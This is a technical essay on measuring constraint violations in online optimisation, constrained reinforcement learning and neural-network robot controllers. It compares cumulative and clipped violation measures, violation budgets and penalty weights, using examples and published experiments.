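If a single constraint value alternates between $+1$ and $-1$, the first measure never exceeds 1, however long the game lasts. The second is about $T/2$, because the learner breaks the constraint in half of the rounds. Some papers add the clipped values of each constraint over time before taking the length of the vector. Yi and colleagues show that this changes the cumulative constraint violation by a factor of at most $\sqrt m$. With a single constraint, both versions equal the cumulative violation $S$ of a rollout.

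Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, had adopted the clipped measures earlier because rounds that strictly satisfied the constraints could hide violations in the older bounds. In their toy example, an algorithm designed for the long-term constraint chooses points that oscillate around the boundary of the permitted region, while one that clips the constraint values follows the boundary closely.

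Yuan and Lamperski prefer the squared measure because it counts large violations more heavily. A bound on the sum of squares also bounds the plain sum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of $T$ residuals is at most $\sqrt{TS}$, where $S$ is the sum of their squares, so if $S$ is of order $\sqrt T$, the residuals add up to at most order $T^{3/4}$. For a single smooth constraint, they also prove that if the violation starts out at most of order $T^{-1/6}$, it stays that small in every round, which a bound on a sum alone would not guarantee.

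Yi and colleagues bound the cumulative constraint violation at order $T^{1/4}$ while keeping the regret at order $\sqrt T$. Mahdavi and colleagues had reached order $T^{3/4}$ on a less strict measure, which permits cancellation. Ignoring constant factors, after 10,000 rounds the bound is 10 for Yi and colleagues and 1,000 for Mahdavi and colleagues.

These guarantees require convex costs and constraints, and a neural network's rollout cost is not a convex function of its weights. The definition still applies to neural controllers, so each step's constraint value is clipped before the values are added.

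### Error cancellation between episodes

The same question comes up in reinforcement learning, where the standard model of a constrained task is the constrained Markov decision process. In each of $H$ steps, a policy chooses an action $a_t$ in a state $s_t$, and chance determines the next state. Besides the main cost, every step has constraint costs $c_{i,t}$, and the policy has to keep the expected total of each below a limit $B_i$:

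$$V_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_{i,t}(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le B_i.$$

A learning algorithm tries a policy $\pi_j$ in each episode $j$ and improves it for the next. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, define two measures of its violations over $K$ episodes:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_+=\max_i\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big[V_i(\pi_j)-B_i\big]_+,\qquad \mathrm{Reg}=\max_i\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(V_i(\pi_j)-B_i\big).$$

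A bound on $\mathrm{Reg}_+$ implies the same bound on $\mathrm{Reg}$, but not the reverse, because the signed sum allows "error cancellations", in which episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. If the limit is 25 and an algorithm alternates between policies with expected costs of 35 and 15, then after 100 episodes $\mathrm{Reg}$ is zero and $\mathrm{Reg}_+$ is 500.

Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms. They could bound the clipped sum for the two that plan by linear programming, but only the signed sum for the two that adjust a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a penalty weight on violations. This left a gap, since many practical methods use multipliers.

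*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) calls the clipped sum strong regret and the signed sum weak regret. It states the constraint as a floor on a reward instead of a ceiling on a cost, which only reverses the signs. The paper attributes the cancellation to how the policies are learned. Algorithms that adjust a multiplier tend to oscillate around the best safe policy, so the policies are right on average while individual ones keep breaking the constraint.

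To see whether this happens in practice, they simulated a small random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and made the reward conflict with the constraint. The standard algorithm kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran it. A higher learning rate made the oscillations faster but no smaller. A modified algorithm, with extra terms that damp the oscillations, settled on a safe policy. The standard algorithm did better than the modified one on weak regret but worse on strong regret.

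The weak regret for the main objective could be negative, meaning that the policies did better on average than the best safe policy. They could do so only by breaking the constraint, so an unusually good score on the task can be a sign of violations.

Müller and colleagues prove that their algorithm's strong regret grows no faster than about $K^{0.93}$. Each episode with a violation of at least $\varepsilon$ adds at least $\varepsilon$ to the strong regret, so the share of such episodes must shrink to zero as $K$ grows. The guaranteed decline is slow, since $K^{0.93}/K$ is still 0.38 after a million episodes, but the algorithm did better in simulations than the bound suggests. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) presents an earlier method that also avoids cancellation. That method starts with a phase that uses a policy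 satisfying the constraints by a margin, but Müller and colleagues judge that it requires too much computation.

Strong regret is still looser than a sum of residuals over time steps, because it clips only once per episode, after taking the expected total. An algorithm with zero strong regret may incur constraint costs at many steps, as long as their expected total in each episode stays within the limit.

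### Budgets for violation

Safe reinforcement learning mostly works with such limits. Its common benchmarks descend from Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, and a widely used successor is Safety Gymnasium. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, use nine of its tasks. In the navigation tasks, a simulated robot incurs costs for entering unsafe regions, and in the locomotion tasks, for moving too fast. The formal requirement is

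$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le B,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. In the experiments, the limit on the average cost per episode is 25 for every task.

A policy with an average cost of 24 therefore counts as compliant, although it regularly does what the cost is meant to discourage. In the CarGoal task, the policy trained with Belouadah and colleagues' own method has an average cost of 24.0 and counts as safe. A policy trained with an older method has a slightly higher return, but its average cost is 26.8, so it counts as a failure. Both policies enter the unsafe regions. A method that maximises return can be expected to use most of its cost budget, and the new method's average costs in the four navigation tasks are between 23.4 and 24.4.

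The average also doesn't show how costs are distributed across episodes. An average of 24 could mean 24 in every episode, or nothing in nine episodes and 240 in the tenth. If the cost is 1 for each step in violation, whether a controller stays within its budget also depends on the length of the time step. The late-braking robot is outside its safe set for 14 steps when each step lasts 0.1 seconds, which is well within a budget of 25, but for 73 steps when each lasts 0.02 seconds, which is far over it.

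Belouadah and colleagues add two measures of safety during training. Violation frequency is the share of epochs, after the first 30 per cent of training, in which the average cost exceeds the limit. Time to safety is the number of epochs the algorithm takes to get back under the limit. These measures show oscillations that the final average would miss, but neither counts violations when the average cost is within the limit. If the limit is 25, an algorithm whose average cost is 24.9 in every epoch has a violation frequency of zero.

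There are reasonable arguments for budgets. An algorithm that knows nothing about its environment can't tell which actions are unsafe until it has tried some, so Müller and colleagues note that learning without any violations is impossible unless we make further assumptions. A budget also suits quantities such as wear, where a small amount is acceptable, but it poorly suits a requirement to avoid an obstacle at every step.

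Setting the budget to zero would restore that requirement, because if no cost is negative and their expected sum is zero, then every cost is zero with probability one. But Belouadah and colleagues and Müller and colleagues both assume that some policy has an expected total cost strictly below the budget, which is impossible when the budget is zero. Yuan and Lamperski meet the same difficulty in online optimisation, where one of the existing algorithms needs a point at which the constraint function is strictly below zero, and a clipped constraint function is never negative.

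## What do experiments find when cost and violation are reported together?

### What the penalty buys

Min and Azizan compared five controllers on the wheeled robot with two elliptical obstacles, training each network five times. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the cost over the five runs, and the total violation of the barrier condition along each rollout.

| Controller | Cost | Maximum violation | Mean violation |
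|---|---|---|---|
| Network without a penalty | 421.92 ± 0.15 | 157.62 | 118.92 |
| Network with a soft penalty | 480.10 ± 0.54 | 6.92 | 3.95 |
| DC3 | 480.21 ± 0.71 | 6.86 | 3.88 |
| HardNet-Aff | 518.85 ± 8.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Barrier-function quadratic program | 948.32 | 0 | 0 |

DC3 corrects the network's commands with gradient steps, and HardNet-Aff ends in a projection layer. At each state, the quadratic program finds the permitted command closest to the command of a simple controller that ignores the obstacles.

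A robot that never moved would satisfy the barrier condition, but it would stay about 3.8 units from the goal throughout the one-second rollout, at an average cost of about 1,417. All five controllers have much lower average costs.

The network trained without a penalty has the lowest cost but is by far the least safe. Adding the penalty reduces the maximum violation by about 96 per cent and the mean violation by 97 per cent, and raises the cost by 14 per cent. The resulting policy's plotted path appears to avoid both ellipses, and its cost is 7.5 per cent lower than that of HardNet-Aff, the lowest-cost controller without violations.

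That lower cost comes from the violations that remain. Going from the unpenalised network to HardNet-Aff adds about 97 to the cost. Removing the first 97 per cent of the mean violation adds 58, and removing the last 3 per cent adds the other 39. Per unit of violation removed, the last part adds about 19 times as much cost as the first. A policy that stops just short of full compliance therefore avoids a large share of the added cost.

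The figure of 39 may overstate how much satisfying the constraint raises the cost, because HardNet-Aff may not be the lowest-cost policy that satisfies it. Its cost varied much more between training runs than that of the penalised network, which suggests that further training could have improved the policy in some runs. But the gap is more than four times the larger standard deviation, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain it.

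Comparing the penalised network with the quadratic program would overstate how much violating the constraint lowers cost. The network's cost is 49 per cent lower, but most of that difference has nothing to do with violations, since HardNet-Aff satisfies the same constraint at little more than half the quadratic program's cost. The networks learn to reduce the cost of the whole trajectory, whereas the quadratic program chooses each command without considering the rest of it.

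DC3 and the penalised network differ by 0.11 in cost and 0.06 in maximum violation, both within the variation between runs. DC3's corrections therefore did not measurably improve either one here, but they raised the computing time on the test set from 0.22 to 15.71 milliseconds. HardNet-Aff took 2.71 milliseconds.

Min and Azizan do not state the penalty weight, so the 96 per cent applies to one unknown setting, and a heavier penalty might have left less violation at a higher cost. They also do not say whether they multiplied the residuals by the time step when adding them up. An accumulated violation of 6.92 means an average residual of about 6.9 if they did and about 0.14 if they didn't.

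It is also unclear whether the maximum is the total for the worst start or the average over all starts for the worse of the two obstacles. The paper's general definition of its maximum matches the second reading. The numbers fit it too, because the larger of two values can't exceed twice their mean, and no maximum in the table does. On that reading, the penalised policy's average total is 6.92 for the worse obstacle and 0.98 for the other, and its total for the worst start could be well above 6.92.

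### A penalised robot that collides

The penalised network did worse in the control experiment that Zhao and colleagues ran for *CAffNet*, where it drove the robot into obstacles.

The robot must get past three obstacles to reach the origin. Zhao and colleagues trained on 300 random starts, using 15-second rollouts in 0.1-second steps and a linear penalty with a weight of 100. They call the system a single integrator (a point whose velocity is the command) in the caption of their results table, but their text and equations describe a unicycle with a heading. The 13 constraints, which include limits on heading and turning rate, fit only the unicycle.

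The penalised network had an average cost of about 438,000 and violated 2.60 per cent of the constraints. CAffNet, the paper's own network with built-in constraints, violated none and had an average cost of about 862,000. The network that violated constraints again had the lower cost, this time by 49 per cent, although CAffNet's cost varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 229,000.

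The share of 2.60 per cent means that the robot was in violation at about a third of the time steps if it broke one of its 13 constraints at a time, as the ratio of the published maximum to the mean suggests.

HardNet also fails here, with a cost of about 451,000 and 2.60 per cent of the constraints violated. Its guarantee holds only when there are no more constraints than network outputs, but this robot has 13 constraints and two commands. Zhao and colleagues chose the experiment to show this limitation, and they added the soft penalty to HardNet's training too. The same method can therefore have zero violations in one experiment and collide in another, depending on whether the problem meets its assumptions.

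The costs and the violations in this experiment seem to come from different runs. Zhao and colleagues average the cost over the training samples but measure violations on test samples, and for the control task they list a single test start, 4.5 metres from the goal. This may explain why the penalised network has the lowest cost in the table even though, in the plotted run, it collides and ends up far from the goal. The cost includes a million times the squared final distance in metres, so ending 0.7 metres from the goal would add 490,000, which is more than the network's published average cost. The penalised network therefore probably had a high cost on the run where it collided.

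The penalty was also small compared with the cost. At the reported mean violation of 0.0102, the penalties over 150 steps and 13 constraints add up to about 2,000, less than half a per cent of the average cost. The experiment is good evidence that a penalty of this size allows collisions, but it provides little evidence about a penalty a hundred times as large.

### When the violator also costs more

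Violating constraints does not always lower a controller's cost. In one experiment in *HardNet++*, Goertzen and colleagues trained networks to plan ten steps ahead for a unicycle that has to pass one elliptical obstacle. Each network outputs the whole plan at once, as 30 numbers for the states and 20 for the commands. The researchers compared the networks' plans from 100 random starts with those of a conventional solver.

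| Measure | HardNet++, average / worst | DC3, average / worst | Soft penalty, average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost above the solver's | 1.4% / 18% | 13.6% / 122% | 24.8% / 123% |
| Residual of the dynamics | 0.0013 / 0.058 | 0 / 0 | 0.0085 / 0.209 |
| Residual of the obstacle constraint | 0.000045 / 0.0057 | 0.00021 / 0.066 | 0.000185 / 0.0446 |

The penalised network has the highest cost and the largest errors in the dynamics. HardNet++, which repeatedly corrects the plan until it nearly satisfies the constraints, does better in every row of the table. It still has some violations, with a worst obstacle residual of 0.0057.

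For the penalised network, the worst obstacle residual is 0.0446, about 240 times the average. The 100 plans contain 1,000 obstacle residuals, which add up to about 0.185, so the worst one accounts for nearly a quarter of the total. Even this violation is shallow, since the point is only about 2 per cent of the way from the ellipse's edge to its centre, or roughly 0.03 units inside an obstacle 2.8 units long.

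The dynamics matter more here because these networks predict the states instead of leaving them to a simulator. The penalised network can therefore plan a position that its commands would not reach. Its worst error of this kind, 0.209, is almost five times its worst obstacle residual. Even if every planned position avoids the obstacle, the real robot could still hit it.

Goertzen and colleagues also record an excess cost of zero for any plan that costs less than the solver's. Breaking a constraint is one way to produce such a plan, so this measure hides any saving from violations. We can conclude that the penalised network had a high cost on average, but not that its violations never lowered the cost.

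The gap is far larger in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, in which Zhao and colleagues simulated a single integrator with three obstacles. They trained the networks in this table to learn the constant $\alpha$ in the barrier condition together with the controller, but set $\alpha$ by hand for the quadratic programs.

| Controller | Cost | Maximum violation | Mean violation | Constraints broken |
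|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with a soft penalty | 19,000,000 | 5.59 | 0.51 | 2.67% |
| HardNet | 502,000 | 1.13 | 0.10 | 2.97% |
| Quadratic program, constant 0.1 | 1,095 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Quadratic program, constant 10 | 379 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| CAffNet | 226 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

This order is the reverse of Min and Azizan's. Here the controllers that violate the constraints have the highest costs, and the penalised network's cost is about 84,000 times that of CAffNet.

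Not much can be concluded from that ratio. Zhao and colleagues define the cost as the mean squared difference between the controller's command and that of a simple controller that heads straight for the goal. The simple controller therefore has a cost of zero, even though they describe it as unsafe, so we would expect controllers that violate the constraints to have low costs. The reported costs also seem too large for this definition. Zhao and colleagues say they clip both commands to between −1 and 1 in each direction, so the squared difference is at most 8. Even CAffNet's 226 must then be a total over many steps, and a total over the 1,000 steps of a ten-second run can't exceed 8,000. The penalised network's 19 million must include something else, perhaps penalties or commands from before the clipping. That figure is a mean over five runs, with a standard deviation of 22 million.

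The two quadratic programs both have zero violations, but one has almost three times the cost of the other because its constant allows only a very slow approach to an obstacle. With the constant at 0.1, the robot did not reach the goal. The cost of full compliance therefore depends heavily on how strict the designer makes the constraint.

Each controller satisfies the barrier condition with its own constant, so the zeros in the table do not all refer to the same test. A robot that just satisfies the condition with a constant of 10 would violate it with a constant of 0.1. All the controllers have the same safe set, so the share of time each spends outside it would have been a fairer measure.

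### Excluding violators before ranking by cost

One way to correct a ranking by cost is to remove every controller that violates the constraint. In Min and Azizan's experiment, this leaves HardNet-Aff and the quadratic program, and HardNet-Aff has a much lower cost. In both of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, CAffNet has the lowest cost of the remaining controllers.

This procedure is right when the constraint is a real requirement, such as not hitting a person. A lower-cost controller that violates the constraint has solved an easier problem, so its cost is not comparable to that of a controller that satisfies it.

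The controllers that remain still have to be compared on cost, because a controller can satisfy the constraints and fail at its task. The parked robot satisfies Min and Azizan's constraint. Zhao and colleagues saw a less artificial example in the *CAffNet* experiment, when they trained a network without constraints and corrected its commands only afterwards. The robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal.

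The procedure's usefulness depends on the constraint, and a cautious constraint can exclude a controller that does no harm. If Min and Azizan had excluded controllers for touching an obstacle instead of for breaking the barrier condition, the penalised policy might have stayed in the ranking and beaten HardNet-Aff, with a cost of 480 against 519. It seems to avoid contact in the plotted run, but they do not report how often each controller made contact, so we can't tell whether it did so from every start.

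The result can also depend on the numerical tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, all three of the networks that Goertzen and colleagues tested would fail. With a tolerance of 0.01 on the obstacle constraint alone, only HardNet++ would pass. If the same tolerance also applied to the dynamics, HardNet++ would fail too, because its worst dynamics error is 0.058. Experimenters should therefore fix the constraint and the tolerance before the test, and measure cost and violation on the same runs.

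Safe reinforcement learning excludes controllers in the same way, but its budgets set the limit above zero. OmniSafe's *Case Study*, which compares safe reinforcement learning algorithms, finds that violations under one popular algorithm often oscillate strongly during training, so whether the final policy stays within the budget can depend on when training stops.

### Plotting cost against violation

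The alternative is to keep every controller and plot its cost against its violation. A controller is dominated if another one is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Someone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose a dominated controller.

In Min and Azizan's experiment, HardNet-Aff dominates the quadratic program. The unpenalised network, the penalised network and HardNet-Aff all survive, and choosing among them requires a judgement about how bad a violation is. One can express that judgement as a price $w$ per unit of mean violation and rank the controllers by

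$$\text{cost} + w\times\text{mean violation}.$$

The unpenalised network ranks best when $w$ is below about 0.5. The penalised network and DC3 are nearly tied for best between there and about 10, and HardNet-Aff ranks best above 10. Ranking by cost alone amounts to setting $w$ to zero, and excluding controllers that violate the constraints amounts to making it infinite.

Published combined scores fix in advance how heavily violations count against reward, and that weighting can determine the result. In Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an older experiment with agents that create or remove patterns, the score adds 75 times the reward to a bonus of up to 25 for speed, then subtracts 200 times the side effects. On the harder task, creating patterns, every agent scored below zero, which is worse than an agent that does nothing. With a smaller multiplier for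 side effects, some agents might have done better than the inactive one. Readers can't tell which from the combined score alone, but they could easily work it out from separate figures for reward and side effects.

A plot of the whole trade-off between cost and violation is fair when harm grows with the size of the violation and some violation is acceptable, as with a room that gets slightly too warm. It also helps a designer choose a penalty weight. For a requirement such as avoiding people, the plot can still show how much compliance raises the cost, but a low cost can't make up for a collision.

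The comparison also needs more than one point per method. Training a penalised network with a single weight gives one point on a trade-off curve, and retraining it with other weights gives the rest. Weights & Biases did this for its agents and found that the shape of the curve depends on the task. In pattern removal, the weight made little difference as long as it was small, but the trade-off became abrupt at a weight of about 0.35. Testing only two or three weights could easily miss such a change.

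None of the four robot experiments includes a range of penalty weights. For Min and Azizan's robot, the most useful missing results are those between the penalised network, which has a mean violation of 3.95 at a cost of 480, and HardNet-Aff, which has no violations at a cost of 519. If a heavier penalty reduced the mean violation to 0.1 at a cost of 490, most of HardNet-Aff's extra cost would be due to its design or training. If the same reduction raised the cost to 515, the extra cost would mostly be due to satisfying the constraint.

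## Why does minimising a penalised cost leave violations?

All the penalised networks in these experiments broke their constraints. Training may have failed to find the policy with the lowest penalised cost, or that policy may itself break the constraints. To see how much the objective alone can explain, suppose that training always finds that policy.

### Squared penalties

A problem with one variable is enough to show the difficulty. A machine's cost is $(x-a)^2$, so it does best at position $a$, but it must not go beyond $b$, which is one unit short of $a$. With a squared penalty, the problem becomes

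$$\min_x\ (x-a)^2 + w\,\max(0,\,x-b)^2,\qquad a-b=1.$$

The constrained solution is $x=b$, at a cost of 1. If $v=x-b$ is the violation, the penalised objective for $v\ge 0$ is $(1-v)^2+wv^2$, which is lowest at

$$v=\frac{1}{1+w}.$$

The violation is 0.5 when the weight is 1, 0.091 when it is 10 and 0.0099 when it is 100, but no finite weight brings it to zero.

Violations remain because the squared penalty has zero slope at the limit, whatever its weight. The cost is still falling there at a rate of 2 per unit, so a small enough violation always lowers the total. For example, if the machine goes 0.001 too far, its cost falls by about 0.002, while a penalty with a weight of 100 adds only 0.0001.

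This happens whenever relaxing the constraint would lower the cost. Min and Azizan trained their soft-constrained robot with a squared penalty, so we should expect some violation even after perfect training. A heavier weight would have reduced the violation but not removed it. That may be enough if the machine can tolerate a violation of a known size. In the example, a designer who can accept a violation of 0.01 needs a weight of 99.

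### Linear penalties

With a linear penalty, the objective for $v\ge 0$ is $(1-v)^2+wv$. The penalty now has slope $w$ starting at the limit itself. The violation at the minimum is $1-w/2$ for $w<2$ and exactly zero for $w\ge 2$.

The threshold of 2 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable cost falls as the constraint is relaxed. If the limit moves from $b$ to $b+\varepsilon$, the best cost falls from 1 to $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, or about $1-2\varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon$. Under a linear penalty, violating the constraint no longer lowers the penalised cost once the weight $w$ reaches the multiplier. A squared penalty has zero slope at zero violation, so a small enough violation lowers the penalised cost at any finite weight. For large weights, the remaining violation is roughly the multiplier divided by $2w$.

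Mathematicians call a penalty exact if some finite weight makes the penalised problem and the constrained problem have the same solutions. Take the problem of minimising $f(x)$ subject to $g_i(x)\le 0$ for several constraints, and suppose that $f$ and every $g_i$ are convex and that a solution $x^*$ has multipliers $\lambda_i$. The exact-penalty theorem says that if $w$ is larger than every $\lambda_i$, the points that minimise

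$$f(x)+w\sum_i \max\big(0,\,g_i(x)\big)$$

are exactly the solutions of the constrained problem.

The proof is short. In a convex problem, $x^*$ also minimises $f(x)+\sum_i\lambda_i g_i(x)$, and the value there is $f(x^*)$, because a multiplier is zero unless its constraint is at its limit. For every $x$, then,

$$f(x)+w\sum_i \max\big(0,\,g_i(x)\big)\ \ge\ f(x)+\sum_i\lambda_i g_i(x)\ \ge\ f(x^*).$$

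If $x$ violates any constraint, the first inequality is strict, so $x$ cannot be a minimiser. Without convexity, a weight above the multipliers guarantees only that $x^*$ is a local minimum of the penalised problem, under some regularity conditions.

Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, applied this theory to controllers that re-plan at every step. With hard constraints, such a controller can fail to find a plan. If a gust pushes a vehicle over a limit, for example, no plan from that state satisfies the constraints. Engineers therefore let the plan exceed its state limits by adjustable amounts, known as slack variables, and penalise the slack. If the penalty is exact, the solver still finds the hard-constrained plan whenever there is one, and breaks a limit only when there isn't. According to *An Exterior/Interior-point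 Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control*, designers typically get this property by including a linear term in the penalty. They can lose it if the term is too small, but a very large term can also do harm.

Adding a multiplier term can fix a squared penalty in a similar way. In the one-variable example, the term $2(x-b)$ cancels the slope of the cost at the limit, so the minimum is at $b$ for any $w$. Belouadah and colleagues combine a squared penalty with such a term in their reinforcement learning method. They prove that adding the squared penalty to the constrained problem does not change its KKT solutions, the points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. However, a person or an algorithm still has to find the multiplier.

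### One weight for many starting states

A controller faces a different optimisation problem in every state, and each problem has its own multiplier. If the gap between the machine's preferred position and its limit is $\delta$ instead of 1, the multiplier is $2\delta$, and a linear penalty leaves a violation of $\delta-w/2$ whenever that is positive. A weight of 2 is exact for every gap up to 1 but leaves a violation of 9 when the gap is 10, so a designer who tuned the weight only on starts with small gaps would see no violations.

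Training minimises an average over starting states. This doesn't by itself cause violations if the policy can choose freely for each start, because the average is lowest when the cost plus penalty is lowest for every start. To prevent violations, the penalty weight must then exceed the largest multiplier among all the starts. Rare starts don't need a larger weight than common ones, since rarity scales down their costs and penalties by the same factor.

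It is different if the policy has to compromise between starts. Suppose that the limit applies in only 1 per cent of runs, and that the machine has no sensor to show which runs those are. It must choose the same $x$ every time, and the average objective is

$$(1-v)^2+0.01\,w\,v.$$

The violation is now $1-w/200$, so the weight has to reach 200 instead of 2 to eliminate it. With a weight of 100, the machine exceeds the limit by 0.5 in every run where the limit applies, yet the average residual is only 0.005. A network with complete information and plenty of capacity doesn't have to make this compromise, but a small network or one with poor sensors may.

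Even for a single plan, the best penalty weight may change over time. Hovd and Braatz (2004) report in *Handling State and Output Constraints in MPC Using Time-dependent Weights* that well-designed time-dependent weights improve control of plants that first respond in the wrong direction.

### Was CAffNet's penalty large enough?

The penalised robot that hit obstacles in the *CAffNet* experiment had a linear penalty with a weight of 100, so its penalty could have been exact. But its objective also included 1,000 times its squared distance from the goal at every 0.1-second step, and a terminal cost of a million times the squared final distance. Zhao and colleagues do not calculate any multipliers, so we can only infer from these weights whether the penalty was exact.

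Suppose that the robot is 2 metres from the goal and heading straight for it, with an obstacle ahead, and that the barrier function measures distance in metres. A command that breaks the barrier condition by 0.1 m/s for one step adds 10 to the penalty and takes the robot up to 1 centimetre further. If it gains the full centimetre, the distance term at the next step is about 3,960 instead of 4,000. The violation therefore lowers the total cost by about 30, even if the robot loses that centimetre immediately afterwards. Being a centimetre closer to the obstacle also makes the barrier condition stricter by 0.01 m/s, which adds only 1 to the penalty at each later step.

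If the robot keeps its lead and drives on to the goal at 1 m/s, it saves about 400. That corresponds to a multiplier of about 4,000, or 40 times the weight. From 4.5 metres away, the same calculation gives about 20,000.

The terminal cost matters most for a robot that an obstacle has delayed. If the robot would finish 10 centimetres from the goal, moving one centimetre closer lowers that cost by 1,900. For a robot that reaches the goal with time to spare, the terminal cost has almost no effect on the multiplier, because the slope of the squared distance is zero at the goal.

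So the weight of 100 was probably well below the multiplier in many of the states where an obstacle held the robot back, and even a perfect optimiser would have broken the constraints there. The estimate is rough. It ignores detours, and within half a metre of the goal a single step reduces the cost by less than the penalty. The objective also can't explain everything in the plotted run, because the robot not only broke the constraints but ended far from the goal. A perfect optimiser would have avoided ending there, since a large final distance adds so much to the cost.

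### When the problem is not convex

A rollout's cost is not a convex function of a network's weights, so the exact-penalty theorem does not apply to it directly. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, use a small example to show what can go wrong:

$$\min_{0\le x\le \pi/2}\ \cos x\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sin x\le 0.5.$$

The cosine falls as $x$ grows, so the solution is the largest permitted value, $x=\pi/6$. The cost there is 0.866 and the multiplier is 0.577.

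There are two ways to soften this constraint, and it is important not to confuse them. A weighted sum adds the constraint function itself, while a violation penalty adds only the amount by which it exceeds the limit:

$$\text{weighted sum: }\ \cos x+c\,\sin x,\qquad \text{violation penalty: }\ \cos x+w\max(0,\ \sin x-0.5).$$

No weight $c$ gives the weighted sum its minimum at $\pi/6$, the solution of the constrained problem. The function $\cos x+c\sin x$ is concave (its graph bulges upwards) on this interval, so its minimum is always at one of the ends. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where $\sin x$ is 0 and the constraint is satisfied, but the cost is the highest on the interval. If $c=1$, the sum is equally low at both ends. Setting $c$ to the multiplier, which is the right choice in a convex problem,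 gives the sum its maximum at $\pi/6$.

The violation penalty does better, but it needs a larger weight than you would expect from the multiplier. At $\pi/6$ there is no violation, so the total is 0.866 for any weight. At $\pi/2$ the cost is zero and the residual is 0.5, so the total is $0.5w$.

| Weight | Total at $\pi/6$ | Total at $\pi/2$ | Is $\pi/6$ a local minimum? | Lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
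| 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.25 | No | $\pi/2$ |
| 1.0 | 0.866 | 0.50 | Yes | $\pi/2$ |
| 1.7 | 0.866 | 0.85 | Yes | $\pi/2$ |
| 1.8 | 0.866 | 0.90 | Yes | $\pi/6$ |

The solution becomes a local minimum once the weight exceeds the multiplier, 0.577, but it becomes the global minimum only above 1.732, three times as much. Between those values, a perfect optimiser would choose the violation, while gradient descent may find the solution if it starts on the solution's side of the hump between the two points. In the convex example, the violation shrank steadily as the weight rose. Here a perfect optimiser violates the constraint by 0.5 at a weight of 1.7 and not at all at 1.8, so a designer who tried a few weights below the threshold would see no improvement.

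### What the argument against fixed penalties covers

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a fixed weighted sum is often the wrong default for a requirement that must not be traded away. They exempt classical methods that penalise violations, so their cosine example does not count against the penalties on residuals that Min and Azizan or Zhao and colleagues used. The example does show why such penalties can need large weights.

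They also object that tuning the weights takes many training runs. In one of their experiments, at most half of a network's connections could be active, and finding a weight that came within one percentage point of that target took seven runs. In another, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 weights from zero to 100, and none gave exactly 70 per cent. A weight of 1 gave 54 per cent, and the next weight they tried, 2.15, gave 75 per cent but reduced accuracy to 74 per cent. A method that adjusts the weight during training settled at 1.83 and met the target with an accuracy of 84 per cent.

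This evidence is weaker against violation penalties. A weighted sum needs almost exactly the right weight, because too much pushes the solution well inside the limit. In theory, an exact penalty only needs a large enough weight, because extra weight cannot reduce a residual that is already zero.

Their remaining objection is about accountability and applies to both kinds of penalty. Lowering a weight relaxes the requirement but looks like ordinary tuning, whereas raising a stated limit from 0.5 to 0.6 is a visible change that somebody would have to defend. A violation penalty still keeps the limit in the formula, so an engineer can check the finished controller against it.

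Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences and quantities without a clear threshold. They also concede that a constraint satisfied on the training data may be violated on new data, but point out that penalties have the same weakness.

### A task that no fixed weighting solves

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem with weighted sums of rewards. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that for some constrained tasks, no fixed weights single out the policies that solve them.

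In their example, an agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it may either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. One solution is to toss a fair coin at every step to choose between the two available moves, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

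If we replace the constraints with a weighted reward, each step earns 1 at the base and $w_1$ or $w_2$ in a region.

- If either weight is above 1, the best policy goes to the region with the larger weight and stays there.
- If neither is above 1 and at least one is below it, every best policy spends too little time in at least one region. When both are below 1, for instance, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves only half for two regions that need two thirds.
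- If both are exactly 1, every step earns the same reward and every policy is optimal, including those that never visit one of the regions.

The weights of 1 are the correct multipliers, and they give the correct best value. The weighted reward is always 1 per step, and subtracting the two required thirds leaves a third, which is the largest share of time the agent can spend at the base. But because the weighted reward is the same whatever the agent does, a designer can't use these weights to work out how the agent should behave. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect this to be common, because an ordinary reinforcement learning problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a constrained one often needs a randomised policy. Their method gives the multipliers to the policy as extra inputs and keeps updating them while the agent is running.

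The result depends on adding up rewards rather than violations. If the designer instead subtracts $w$ times the amount by which each region's share of time falls short of a third, any $w$ above 1 makes it best to comply, because each extra percentage point of time at the base beyond the first third adds at least one percentage point to the total shortfall. However, a standard algorithm cannot collect this penalty step by step as a reward, because the shortfall depends on the whole run.

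A requirement to avoid an obstacle at every step does not have this difficulty, because each step has its own residual. If the budget for violations is zero and costs are never negative, the weighted sum and the violation penalty are the same. They differ when the budget is positive, as it is in most safe reinforcement learning benchmarks. In those cases, the example is a reason to be cautious about fixed weights.

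### The case for a large weight

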